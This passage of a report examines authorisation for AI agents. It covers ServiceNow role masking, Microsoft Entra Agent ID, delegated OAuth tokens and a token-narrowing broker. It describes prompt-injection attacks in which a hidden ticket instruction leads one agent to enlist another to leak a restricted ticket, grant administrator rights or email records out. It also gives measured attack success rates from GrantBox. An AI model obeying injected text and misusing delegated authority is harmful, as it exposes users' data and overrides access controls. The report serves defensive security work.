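ServiceNow also offers a setting called role masking, which limits the permissions an agent takes from its caller. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, updated in November 2026, the agent runs only with roles that are on both of two lists:

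agent's roles = caller's roles ∩ roles approved for the agent

Suppose an administrator at the imaginary insurer has roles for claims, payroll and user accounts, but the claims agent is approved only for the claims role. When she calls the agent, it can work on claims but cannot open the payroll or create a user. The same restriction would stop an impostor from using the agent to create an administrator, although he could still read and change claims in her name.

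Masks can also apply in sequence. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes how a mask on a workflow narrows the roles available to its agents, and a mask on an agent narrows those available to its tools. Customers have to set up these masks, and without one, an agent that runs as its caller inherits all of the caller's roles.

The alternative is to give the agent its own account, which ServiceNow calls an AI user. The agent's roles then stay the same whoever calls it, and masks do not apply. ServiceNow suggests this for agents that need more access than their callers have. A separate account prevents the agent from accidentally picking up an administrator's rights, but it lets a junior employee trigger actions that she could not take herself, so the agent could become a confused deputy.

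ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* calls running tools as the logged-in user "user impersonation", but the records also name the agent, which makes this closer to delegation. A better log would still not have corrected the false identity. If the platform accepted an email address as proof of who the user was, the log would identify the agent correctly but list the wrong person as the user.

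### One agent enlisting another

Two months before he published BodySnatcher, Costello described a different problem in the same products. In this case every login was genuine.

AppOmni explains that ServiceNow agents can call on one another when one cannot finish a task alone. Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised support tickets, and the other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update them. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

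The ordinary user filed a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent followed the instruction and called on the second, which copied text from a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where he could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

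The agents had the administrator's permissions because she had started the task, and they did not switch to the lower permissions of the user who wrote the ticket. The platform identified the administrator correctly but still let that user act with her permissions.

Three default settings made the agents available to each other. The standard models supported agent discovery, agents on the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each agent became discoverable when a customer published it. The attack also needed tools that could act without human approval, which depends on how the customer sets up each tool.

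ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed that this was expected behaviour under the default options, and told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's answer is accurate, since the agents did use the permissions of the person who called them. But customers must still find and change settings that, according to Costello, many administrators do not know about. Its answer also does not explain why an ordinary user should be able to obtain a ticket that the access rules deny them.

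Costello recommends splitting agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads text from strangers cannot call one that changes records. He also recommends requiring human approval for powerful tools. Approval is more useful here than in BodySnatcher because the approval request goes to the real administrator, who may notice that asking for a summary of one ticket has led to a change in another.

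### The GrantBox experiment

Costello's tests show that these attacks are possible, but not how often a model would follow a planted instruction. Zhang, Fu and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026), using GrantBox, a closed test environment that gives agents working tools instead of simplified imitations. Its ten MCP servers provide 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email, files and personal data.

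A language model wrote 100 harmless requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible-sounding reason. For every harmless request, the researchers picked five malicious ones at random and inserted them as prompt injections, as if the agent had found them in outside material. This produced 500 attack cases for each model in each of two modes, or 4,000 in all.

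In ReAct mode, the agent chose each tool after seeing the result of the previous one. In Plan-and-Execute mode, it wrote a complete plan before acting.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, ReAct | Attacks that succeeded, Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.20% | 71.20% |
| Gemini3-Flash | 94.60% | 74.60% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.60% | 82.60% |
| Deepseek-v3 | 85.80% | 87.80% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

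Planning helped three of the four models, probably because the agent had a plan to follow before it read the injected text. Zhang and colleagues note that a fixed plan also makes an agent less able to handle surprises. Attacks that tampered with a user's work, such as by changing the status of unfinished tasks, had the highest success rate in most settings. Models asked for confirmation more often when an attack tried to destroy data or disrupt infrastructure, especially in planning mode, but most of these attacks succeeded even in that mode.

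The researchers also suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better, but four models are too few to establish this. GPT-5 did slightly better than Qwen3-Max in ReAct mode and had the best result in planning mode.

The percentages are less precise than they would be with 500 independent cases, because each set of 500 draws on the same 50 malicious requests. If a model is weak against a few of them, that weakness counts many times. The paper also does not define a successful attack, so it is unclear whether an agent had to complete the harmful action or only attempt it.

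### Newer models and outside controls

GrantBox cannot show how newer models would behave, because all four models it tested are now old. Later tests with other methods found much lower rates. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded across models including GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.4. This does not prove that models improved, because the attacks and tasks were different and the average combines old and new models.

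Attack success also depends heavily on where the agent encounters the injected text. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time depending on the model, while attacks through group chats worked on every model. GrantBox inserted its attacks directly into the agent's work, so its rates exclude cases where an attacker's text would never reach the agent.

The lowest success rates, 0.5% to 8.5%, come from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The competition had a stricter standard than most tests because an attack had to cause a harmful action and also conceal it. Participants' failed drafts also counted as attempts.

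Even a rate of 0.5% is not safe if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had that chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

The GrantBox results also provide little evidence about deployments with controls outside the model, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested the models without added defences. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a defence that reduced successful attacks to zero on two benchmarks by separating untrusted text from privileged tools. The defence assumes that the user giving the orders is genuine. ServiceNow's access control lists also worked outside the model, but they would have let the BodySnatcher impostor through because the platform had already identified him as an administrator.

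## An experiment in delegating authority from a user to agents

The ServiceNow agent could create an administrator because it took on all the rights of whoever appeared to be calling it. The alternative is to lend an agent a small part of a user's authority, for one task and a few minutes, using a token that identifies both the user and the agent. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a small program that does this and attacked it, assuming that the attacker already controlled everything the agent's model wrote. With these tokens, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 in the test environment when it had an ordinary bearer token.

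Their program combines ideas from several existing standards, which companies can also use separately.

### A token that names two parties

OAuth Token Exchange (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *RFC 8693*) is a standard way to trade one token for another. It supports both impersonation, where the agent appears to be its user, and delegation, where the agent and user are both identified. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, because nobody is clearly accountable when agents look like their users.

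The imaginary insurer's claims agent would get a delegated token like this:

1. The adjuster signs in and assigns a claim to the agent. Her session has a token that represents her, and an optional entry in it lists the claims agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The agent sends the authorisation server her token and a token of its own. It also names the service it wants to call and the permission it wants.
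3. The server checks both tokens and the list of permitted actors, then issues a new token.
4. The agent presents the new token to the policy database, which checks it before releasing anything.

The new token would contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The adjuster | Shows whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | The claims agent | Shows who is making the request |
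| Audience | The policy database | Lets every other service refuse the token |
| Scope | Read the policy for claim 4417 | Limits what the agent may do |
| Expiry | 10:05, five minutes after issue | Limits how long a copy is useful |

If the agent leaves its own token out of step 2, the result can only be impersonation, so the insurer's server should refuse such requests. The server should also make the agent authenticate. Otherwise, anyone who steals the adjuster's token could exchange it for new tokens.

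The agent needs a separate token for each service. Jones and colleagues explain that a token grants each of its scopes at each of its services, so a token with two scopes and two services grants four combinations, including any that nobody intended.

### How much authority remains

During a task, the agent should have authority to take an action only if the adjuster may take it, the agent's own permissions allow it, and the task needs it.

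remaining authority = adjuster ∩ agent ∩ task

Suppose an action is one operation on one claim, such as reading the file for claim 4417. The insurer's figures might be:

| Set | How to count it | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| What the adjuster may do | 20 operations on each of her 300 claims | 6,000 |
| What the agent may ever do | 5 operations on each of the insurer's 10,000 claims | 50,000 |
| What both may do | 4 shared operations on her 300 claims | 1,200 |
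| What this task needs | 4 operations on one claim | 4 |
| What remains | The operations in all three sets | 3 |

The task involves reading the claim file and the policy and requesting a payment. It also involves changing the policyholder's bank details, because the invoice gives a new account. The insurer has not approved the agent to change bank details, so the adjuster has to do that herself, which is sensible because a new account number may be a sign of fraud.

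Limits on amounts work the same way. If the adjuster may pay up to £2,000, the agent up to £500, and the invoice is for £340, the token should allow a payment of up to £340.

ServiceNow's role masks apply only the first two sets. At the insurer, they would leave the agent with 1,200 actions, including some on 299 claims unrelated to the broken window.

Now suppose the claims agent asks a sub-agent to check the wording of the policy. The sub-agent needs one of the three remaining actions. Its token still has the adjuster as the subject, but the sub-agent is now the actor, and the claims agent appears inside the actor field as the previous one. If Pₙ is the set of permissions after n handovers, the rule for every handover is:

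Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ Pₙ

Each party can pass on only permissions it already has, and should preferably pass on fewer. In this example, the authority shrinks from 6,000 actions to 3 and then to 1.

The task set is the hardest to define, because an agent often discovers what it needs as it works. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that choose permissions by comparing them with a description of the task. The choice may depend on a model and can be wrong. The insurer would do better to fix the permissions for a window claim before any model reads the invoice, so that the person who wrote the invoice cannot influence them.

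### What the other standards add

Token Exchange lets a server issue a narrower token but does not require it to. The token can also record earlier actors, but Jones and colleagues call these "informational only" and tell services to consider only the current actor and the token's main fields when they decide on access. Suppose the insurer wants its payment service to refuse any request that has passed through the public chatbot on its website. The chatbot would appear in the token as an earlier actor, so the payment service should not refuse the request on that basis. The authorisation server would have to apply the insurer's rule when it issued the token.

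The record may also be lost when the token type changes. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an early draft for a standard, observes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

**Resource indicators.** A server can fill in the audience field correctly only if it knows where the agent will use the token. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines a parameter that the agent uses to name the service. If someone breaks into the policy database and copies the tokens that agents present there, the payment service can refuse them because their audience field names the database.

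**Tokens tied to a key.** A thief could still use a copied token at the policy database. There are two standard ways to tie the token to a private key. One is mutual TLS, which *RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, applies to OAuth. When the agent opens an encrypted connection, it presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token carries a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, and the service rejects the request if the fingerprint does not match the certificate presented.

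The other method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), requires the agent to sign a short statement for each request. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) specifies that the statement contains the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature against the key named in the token. The signature does not cover the body of the request, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to stop anyone changing the amount of a payment. DPoP also cannot stop malicious code running inside the agent's program, because that code can use the key without copying it.

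**Workload identity.** The agent first needs a way to get its key. SPIFFE is a set of standards for giving running programs an identity. SPIRE, described earlier, implements these standards and checks a process before issuing its credential. According to SPIFFE's documentation, a program needs no stored secret to request its identity, and the system replaces keys often and automatically. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* warns that someone who steals a program's key can still impersonate that program until the key expires.

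**Capability tokens.** Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. A macaroon does this with a chain of signatures. HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a signature, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the signature to the key:

s₀ = HMAC(server's secret, "claims access for the adjuster")
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "claim 4417 only")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

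The claims agent holds s₁. To narrow the token for the sub-agent, it adds "read only" to the text, calculates s₂ and hands over the text with s₂ but not s₁. The sub-agent would need s₁ to remove "read only", and it cannot get s₁ from s₂. The server has the secret, so it can check the token by recalculating the whole chain.

The mathematics prevents anyone from widening a token, but does not force them to narrow it before passing it on. A hijacked claims agent could hand its sub-agent the full token for claim 4417, though the sub-agent would still have no access to any other claim.

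### The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules

MCP, the common standard for connecting models to tools, matters here because so many agents use it. Developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's release post for the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) apply OAuth to a server that offers tools over the web. If the insurer put its policy database behind such a server, access would work like this:

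1. The agent's software sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and indicates which authorisation server to use and, usually, which permissions the request needs.
2. The software records the name of that authorisation server, then opens a browser so that the adjuster can approve the access. It has to name the MCP server for which it wants the token.
3. When the answer comes back, the software compares any issuer named in it with the name it recorded. This stops a dishonest authorisation server from collecting credentials that an honest one issued.
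4. The MCP server accepts the token only if the authorisation server issued it for that particular server.

An MCP server often has to call another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the token it received, so the server has to get a separate one. Otherwise the second service would accept a token that was not issued for it. The July version also forbids software from reusing one authorisation server's credentials at another.

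*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that none of the July changes is a new idea in authorisation. The changes are valuable because many developers who use authorisation, which is optional in MCP, will now get the old ideas by default. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent do not follow these rules and take their credentials from their local environment. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote servers in which over 40% offered tools with no authentication. The survey's researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

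The rules also do little for sub-agents. According to the Model Context Protocol's August roadmap (2026), authorisation is still built around a person who approves access in a browser. But agents increasingly run in the cloud for a user who is not present, or pass narrower authority to other agents. The maintainers plan to finish support for DPoP and define a standard way to handle agent identity and delegation, using workload identity and token exchange.

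One rule broadens tokens instead of narrowing them. When an agent needs another permission, its software requests a new token with all the permissions it requested before plus the new one. This saves the user from approving the same things twice, but the token accumulates permissions during a long task. The insurer can limit this by starting each claim with a fresh token.

### Four threats and eight requirements

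Dantuluri and Sundi start from the assumption that an attacker may fully control the model. They trust the authorisation server and the enforcement points, and they assume that programs can reliably prove their workload identity. Their four threats are:

- **Confused deputy.** Injected text leads an agent to use its own legitimate authority for the attacker.
- **Token theft.** An attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
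- **Privilege escalation.** Injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not need.
- **Compromised sub-agent.** An attacker takes over a sub-agent, or one of its tools, that has more authority than its job requires.

They derived eight requirements from these threats. They then read the specifications of nine standards and token formats, including MCP's authorisation rules, and judged which requirements each could meet.

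| Requirement | Rated as fully providing it |
|---|---|
| Every step traces back to a person's grant | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each handover can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A token works only for the program that received it | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Tokens are short-lived | OAuth 2.1, OpenID Connect, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys change automatically | SPIFFE |
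| Revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly | None |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | None |
| Decisions happen outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

No standard meets all eight, and Dantuluri and Sundi found no published profile that combines them for agents that delegate to other agents. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own reading and invite others to check them. Some of the MCP ratings need checking. Their separate assessment of MCP as a framework gives it partial credit for changing keys and for revocation and none for logging, while their comparison of standards gives it partial credit for logging and none for the other two. They also rate MCP as fully providing short-lived tokens, although its rules only recommend them.

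### Four frameworks

They next examined three popular software kits for building agents, along with MCP. They used a different method for each kind:

| Framework | How they examined it | Threats stopped by default | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
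| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 rules | Analysed the specification | Token theft, in part | One in full, five in part |

The scripted agent followed fixed instructions instead of a model's choices. This was a reasonable way to test whether LangGraph would block a forbidden tool call, because the agent's reason for making the call does not affect whether LangGraph blocks it. The other results are based on reading, so they are weaker evidence of how a finished system would behave.

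None of the three kits is presented as an authorisation system, and the result applies only if a developer has not added one. Dantuluri and Sundi report that another researcher, Mellafe Zuvic, reached a similar conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. By default, none of them checked each call again with its actual values, such as the payee and the amount, before running it.

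### Attacking the broker

To meet the requirements, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools and makes its decisions without using a model. At each handover, the broker issues a new token narrowed to the sub-task and tied to the receiving program's workload identity. It then checks every tool call against the token and records the chain of delegation in a log.

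For comparison, they built a default system using the pattern they consider common. It gave the main agent one broad bearer token, which the agent passed unchanged to its sub-agents, and it let the agent decide what was permitted. All four simulated threats succeeded against this system but failed against the broker.

They also made 11 direct attacks on the broker's design. Some tried to forge a token, remove or loosen its restrictions, or attach it to another program. Others used a stolen, expired or malformed token, delegated a token the attacker did not hold, or asked for wider permissions during an exchange. One used a token derived from a token that the broker had already revoked. All 11 failed. The broker also rejected all of 200,000 random or altered tokens, but a random guess at a modern signature has practically no chance of success, so this test mainly rules out gross mistakes in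 the code.

As the researchers expected, a further test showed that a stolen token worked for anyone who could also present the victim's workload identity. Tying a token to a program is therefore only as secure as the system that identifies programs. If an attacker can run code that SPIRE accepts as the claims agent, the rest of the design treats that code as the claims agent.

The figures of 8,100 and 1.5 come from 2,000 randomly generated cases of delegation. As in the insurer example, an action is one tool used on one resource. The compromised sub-agent could reach every action in every case with a bearer token, but with the broker it could reach only the actions in its sub-task, an average of 1.5.

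The size of the difference depends on how Dantuluri and Sundi built the environment. Doubling the number of resources would have doubled the bearer figure and left the broker figure unchanged. They make this point themselves and regard the fixed limit as the real result. The limit follows almost directly from the rule that each handover can only narrow authority. The experiment shows that a short program can apply the rule correctly, at least in a simulation.

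The check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a token took about 5.4. Both are negligible compared with a model call, which takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. A broker on a separate machine would add network delay, and someone would have to run it.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles. The results come from the small broker, not the product. The company has not released the broker's code, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The researchers also have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined, nor tested it with a live model. Nobody yet knows how often it would refuse an action that an honest agent needed to take.

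### Why the decision belongs outside the model

Dantuluri and Sundi's central claim is that a model must never decide what it is permitted to do, because an attacker who controls the model would then control the decision. Their comparison does not test this claim, because they assumed that the attacker had already taken over the model, so the system in which the model decided its own permissions was bound to fail.

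GrantBox and the later tests of real models, in which some injected instructions still succeeded, provide better support. A fixed check returns the same result no matter how many times the attacker rewrites the invoice.

At the insurer, the payment service is the policy enforcement point. It would handle each payment request in this order:

1. Check the token's signature and expiry.
2. Confirm that the audience is the payment service.
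3. Confirm that the caller holds the key to which the token is tied.
4. Ask whether anyone has revoked the token or one from which it derives.
5. Compare the operation, claim number, payee and amount with the token's scope.
6. Allow or refuse the payment, and log the adjuster, the agent and the result.

South recommends leaving the decision to a central authorisation server, so that each service does not need its own rules. The payment service would still have to enforce that decision.

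These checks apply only to requests that pass through them. If the agent can also reach the bank's own website, it can send its request there instead, bypassing the payment service. South warns that agents which operate a browser or a desktop bypass controls built for APIs. An agent using the adjuster's open browser session could take any of the 6,000 actions available to her, whatever its token allowed.

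The check also requires accurate descriptions of actions. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker dealt with simple pairs of tools and resources, and they acknowledge that a real system has to translate each tool call into those terms. A tool called "update claim" might change a phone number or a bank account. If the insurer classifies both changes as the same action, the broker can't distinguish between them.

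A model's judgement can still be useful. The claims agent may notice that an invoice looks odd, and there is no harm in letting it refuse to pay. But it should not be able to authorise a payment that its token does not allow.

### Harmful use of authority that someone properly granted

Suppose the policyholder never had a broken window and the £340 invoice is fake. The agent reads the claim and the policy, then requests the payment. The token is genuine and every action is within its scope, so the enforcement point allows them all. The same happens if a hidden sentence in a real invoice causes the agent to skip a check on the damage.

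The experiment's result for the confused deputy needs qualifying. By Dantuluri and Sundi's own definition, a confused deputy has authority for what it does. A broker that checks only authority must allow any action within the token's scope, so it must have blocked the simulated attack because the action fell outside that scope.

A more detailed scope reduces this problem. If the token specifies the account already on the policy as the payee, injected text cannot send the money elsewhere, but it can still cause the insurer to pay a claim it should have refused.

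Separate tokens also do not limit the total loss. If the agent handles 60 claims a day at up to £500 each, it could lose £30,000 a day without exceeding any token's scope. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a budget and a history for each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. A daily limit at the payment service would do much the same for the insurer.

Data needs its own controls because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to someone. Information-flow systems try to enforce that difference by labelling data and tracking where it goes. They complement narrow tokens, which control an agent's actions regardless of what it has learned.

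### Revoking a chain of tokens

If the adjuster cancels the task, the agent and its sub-agent should both lose their access. Token Exchange does not ensure this. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no close link between the old token and the new one. The standard lets each company decide whether revoking one token also revokes the other.

Even expiry can fail to carry over. Suppose every token lasts ten minutes, and the server checks only that the old token is still valid when it issues a new one. The adjuster's token runs from 10:00 to 10:10. The agent exchanges it at 10:09 and gets a token that lasts until 10:19, which the sub-agent exchanges at 10:18. The sub-agent can then work until 10:28, eighteen minutes after the adjuster's token expired. The remedy is a further rule for each handover:

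expiry of new token ≤ expiry of old token

With this rule, all three tokens would stop working by 10:10.

To cut off access sooner, the enforcement point needs a record of which token came from which. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker keeps this record and refused a token whose parent it had revoked. In their test, every request passed through one broker. A company with many services would have to send each revocation to all of them, or have each service check with a central server on every request.

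The chain may also branch. Two adjusters might delegate work to the same document-checking agent, and if one cancels, the other still needs the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that treats delegations as links in a network. Revoking a link removes the access that depended on it, but the shared agent keeps working as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains.

Revoking an agent's authority does not undo what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, that a saved copy can remain after permission to read the original has ended, and that a message may already be queued. The payment service should therefore check the token again just before it instructs the bank, even if it already did so when the agent made the request.

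### Approval fatigue

With narrow tokens, an agent must ask for permission more often. If the claims agent asked the adjuster to approve three actions on each of 60 claims, she would get 180 requests a day. South expects users to receive thousands of requests as agents multiply and warns that people will approve them by reflex. An approval she gives without reading the request adds no protection, and it records her as having approved the action.

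Approving everything in advance saves her time, but it gives the agent permissions that most tasks will never use. South finds no complete solution to this conflict.

Better design can reduce the number of approval requests. MCP advises servers to ask for all the permissions an operation needs at once, because separate requests make the user give approval several times. South suggests that companies set rules centrally so that employees do not have to approve each tool. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which users set reusable rules to allow an action, refuse it or ask the user. They also describe SUDP, which ties an approval to a standard description of one operation, so that an agent cannot use consent to one payment for another.

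The insurer could treat the adjuster's decision to assign a claim as consent to the three routine actions on it, and ask her again only when something falls outside them. If four of the day's 60 invoices listed a new bank account, she would see four requests instead of 180, each with a specific reason for her to review it.

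## Agents as entries in a company directory: Microsoft Entra Agent ID

A delegated token can name the claims agent as its actor, but the name is of little use unless the insurer also records what the agent is, who is responsible for it and whether it may still run. Companies keep such records about their staff in a directory, such as Microsoft Entra ID. Entra Agent ID extends that directory to AI agents. It is generally available, although *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) listed several of the controls around it as previews in November 2026.

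### The blueprint and the identities made from it

Each company has its own section of Entra, called a tenant. An ordinary program appears there as a service principal, which is Microsoft's version of a service account. Agent ID adds four kinds of record, all of them variants of records that Entra already had:

| Record | What it represents | Example at the insurer | Holds a credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
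| Blueprint | One kind of agent | "Claims agent" | Yes |
| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's presence in one tenant | The insurer's copy of "Claims agent" | No |
| Agent identity | One deployed agent | The household claims agent | No |
| Agent's user account (optional) | The same agent, for systems that accept only users | A mailbox for the household claims agent | No |

Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a sales assistant that several teams use. One blueprint describes the assistant, and each team's copy gets its own agent identity. An administrator can set a rule for all the sales assistants or disable them together.

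Every blueprint and agent identity must also have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for it. The sponsor understands why the company has the agent but does not manage its settings. An optional owner, usually a developer or IT specialist, does that.

### Creation and the first token

Suppose a developer at the insurer creates the "Claims agent" blueprint and names the head of household claims as its sponsor. If the developer had named nobody, Entra would normally have made the developer the sponsor. An automated service that creates agents without a signed-in user must name a sponsor.

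She then creates an identity for the household claims agent, and an administrator approves its permissions. The administrator can approve them for that agent alone. If the blueprint allows agents to inherit a permission, the administrator can instead approve it for every agent made from that blueprint.

The agent has no password or key of its own. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains how it gets a token:

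1. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies which agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra returns an intermediate token, which is valid only for a further exchange.
3. The software exchanges this for a token that represents the household claims agent and is addressed to one service, such as the policy database.

If the adjuster has assigned the claim, the software can request the delegated form of token described earlier, with her as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the agent works through a queue by itself overnight, it is the subject.

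### A change of sponsor or owner

When the head of household claims leaves the company, Entra can email her manager and any co-sponsors, according to Microsoft. It also has a workflow that transfers sponsorship automatically. The insurer could avoid relying on one person by making a group the sponsor, since every member then has a sponsor's rights. Microsoft accepts only certain kinds of group, so that an administrator can quickly and reliably find out who is responsible for an agent (*Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities*, 2026).

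A sponsor can disable an agent or delete it recoverably, but cannot switch it back on. Microsoft's documentation once said otherwise, and *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records the correction in September. This arrangement makes sense because a claims manager who sees strange payments can stop the agent without waiting for the IT department, but someone with technical knowledge must look at it before it runs again.

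If the developer leaves instead, an existing owner or an administrator can add a new owner, but this does not change the blueprint's credential. If the credential is a client secret, which works like a password, and she kept a copy, she could still get tokens as the claims agent. The insurer therefore has to replace both the listed owner and the secret. It could also use a federated credential, which lets Entra accept proof of identity from another system it trusts, so that there is no client secret for a departing developer to copy.

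### Disabling and deleting agents

Microsoft says that disabling a blueprint prevents all its agents from authenticating. The records remain, so investigators can still examine them. A token Entra issued before the blueprint was disabled may keep working until it expires, unless the service that receives it checks whether it has been cancelled.

Deleting a blueprint also deletes its agents and their user accounts, but Microsoft warns that this happens in a background task, which may run hours or days later. In an emergency, the insurer should disable the blueprint first and delete it afterwards.

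Deleted records can be restored for 30 days. Restoring a blueprint's principal does not bring back agents that the task has already removed, so an administrator who deleted the wrong blueprint would have to restore those agents separately. The audit log lists the task as having deleted each agent, so an investigator has to find the earlier deletion of the blueprint to learn which person was responsible.

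Many agents outlast their purpose because nobody decides to remove them. Entra has a free policy that removes inactive agents, but an administrator has to turn it on. The policy follows a fixed timetable, described in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 2026). It notifies owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An agent that prepares the insurer's annual accounts would be disabled long before its next use, so the insurer would have to exclude it. The policy is still a preview, and Microsoft does not recommend it for production systems, but Bradley recommends turning it on after reviewing seasonal agents.

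### Comparison with an ordinary service account

| Field | Ordinary service principal | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | An application | One agent of a recorded kind |
| Where the credential is | On the application's registration or the service principal | Only on the blueprint |
| Identities per registration in one tenant | 1 | Up to 250 |
| Accountable person | Not required | At least one sponsor |
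| Technical owner | Optional | Optional |
| Permissions | Its own | Its own and any inherited from the blueprint, with many powerful roles barred |
| Linked user account | None | One, if needed |
| Disabling | One application at a time | One agent, or every agent of that kind |
| Deletion | Recoverable for 30 days | Recoverable for 30 days; deleting the blueprint also removes its agents |

The sponsor field addresses a problem that Google Cloud described with service accounts, where nobody can tell whether an account is still needed. The insurer can use the blueprint field to list all its claims agents and stop them together. With ordinary service principals, it would have to find and disable each agent separately during an incident.

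Datadog Security Labs found that an agent's inherited permissions take effect when Entra issues a token and do not appear on the agent's own record. A reviewer who checks only that record could underestimate the agent's access.

The inventory also lists only registered agents. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its management service for agents. An agent that runs on an employee's login or a copied API key has no entry. Microsoft began to close one such gap in September by automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, to Agent ID if they did not already have one.

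### Who may create a blueprint

Until recently, only administrators and people with a special developer role could create blueprints. Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026) describes a change scheduled for November 2026 that will let any ordinary user create them unless an administrator turns the setting off. In *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, Redmond (2026) welcomes the setting but objects strongly to having it on by default.

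The default is defensible, because an employee who cannot register an agent may run it on her own login, which is worse. A new blueprint also brings little access, since an administrator normally still has to approve powerful permissions. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*, reports that on the same date blueprints stopped receiving automatic permission to create agent identities, so an administrator has to grant it.

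Redmond's objection is still the stronger argument for a company like the insurer. If hundreds of employees each create an agent and become its sponsor by default, every agent will have a named sponsor, but many of those people will not know what a sponsor should do. The insurer could turn the setting off and give the developer role to the few teams that build agents.

### What a correct record cannot prevent

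Even with a correct directory record, a sentence hidden in an invoice can lead the claims agent to misuse authority it properly holds. A narrow token has the same limitation. Entra records the agent's permissions but not its reasons for using them.

Microsoft's ID Protection for agents, still a preview, identifies agents that appear risky, and Conditional Access, which applies rules at sign-in, can block them. However, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, a Conditional Access rule aimed at an agent identity does not apply when the agent acts on behalf of a user, because the user is the subject of the token. A rule that blocks the claims agent would cover its overnight queue but not the claims that the adjuster assigns to it. To block that work too, the insurer would have to disable the agent or restrict the adjuster.

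Entra limits the damage an agent can do by blocking agents from holding many of its most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, which controls the whole tenant. Datadog Security Labs points out that other sensitive roles remain available, such as the one for managing a company's email system.

The blueprint's credential is a separate weakness, because anyone who controls the blueprint can act as every agent made from it. Compass Security (2026) tested the product and could add credentials only to the blueprint, not to individual agents. This restriction leaves fewer places for a secret to leak and prevents anyone from taking over an agent by adding a key to its individual record.

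The risk grows when a software vendor publishes a blueprint for its customers. If 40 companies each ran 50 agents from it, one credential would cover 2,000 identities in 40 tenants. The attackers in the Drift breach needed a stolen token for each customer, whereas here the vendor's single credential would be enough. Ordinary applications that serve many companies carry the same kind of risk, as Datadog Security Labs acknowledges, but they have only one identity in each tenant. A customer that learns the credential has been stolen can cut off the vendor by deleting the blueprint's principal from its tenant.

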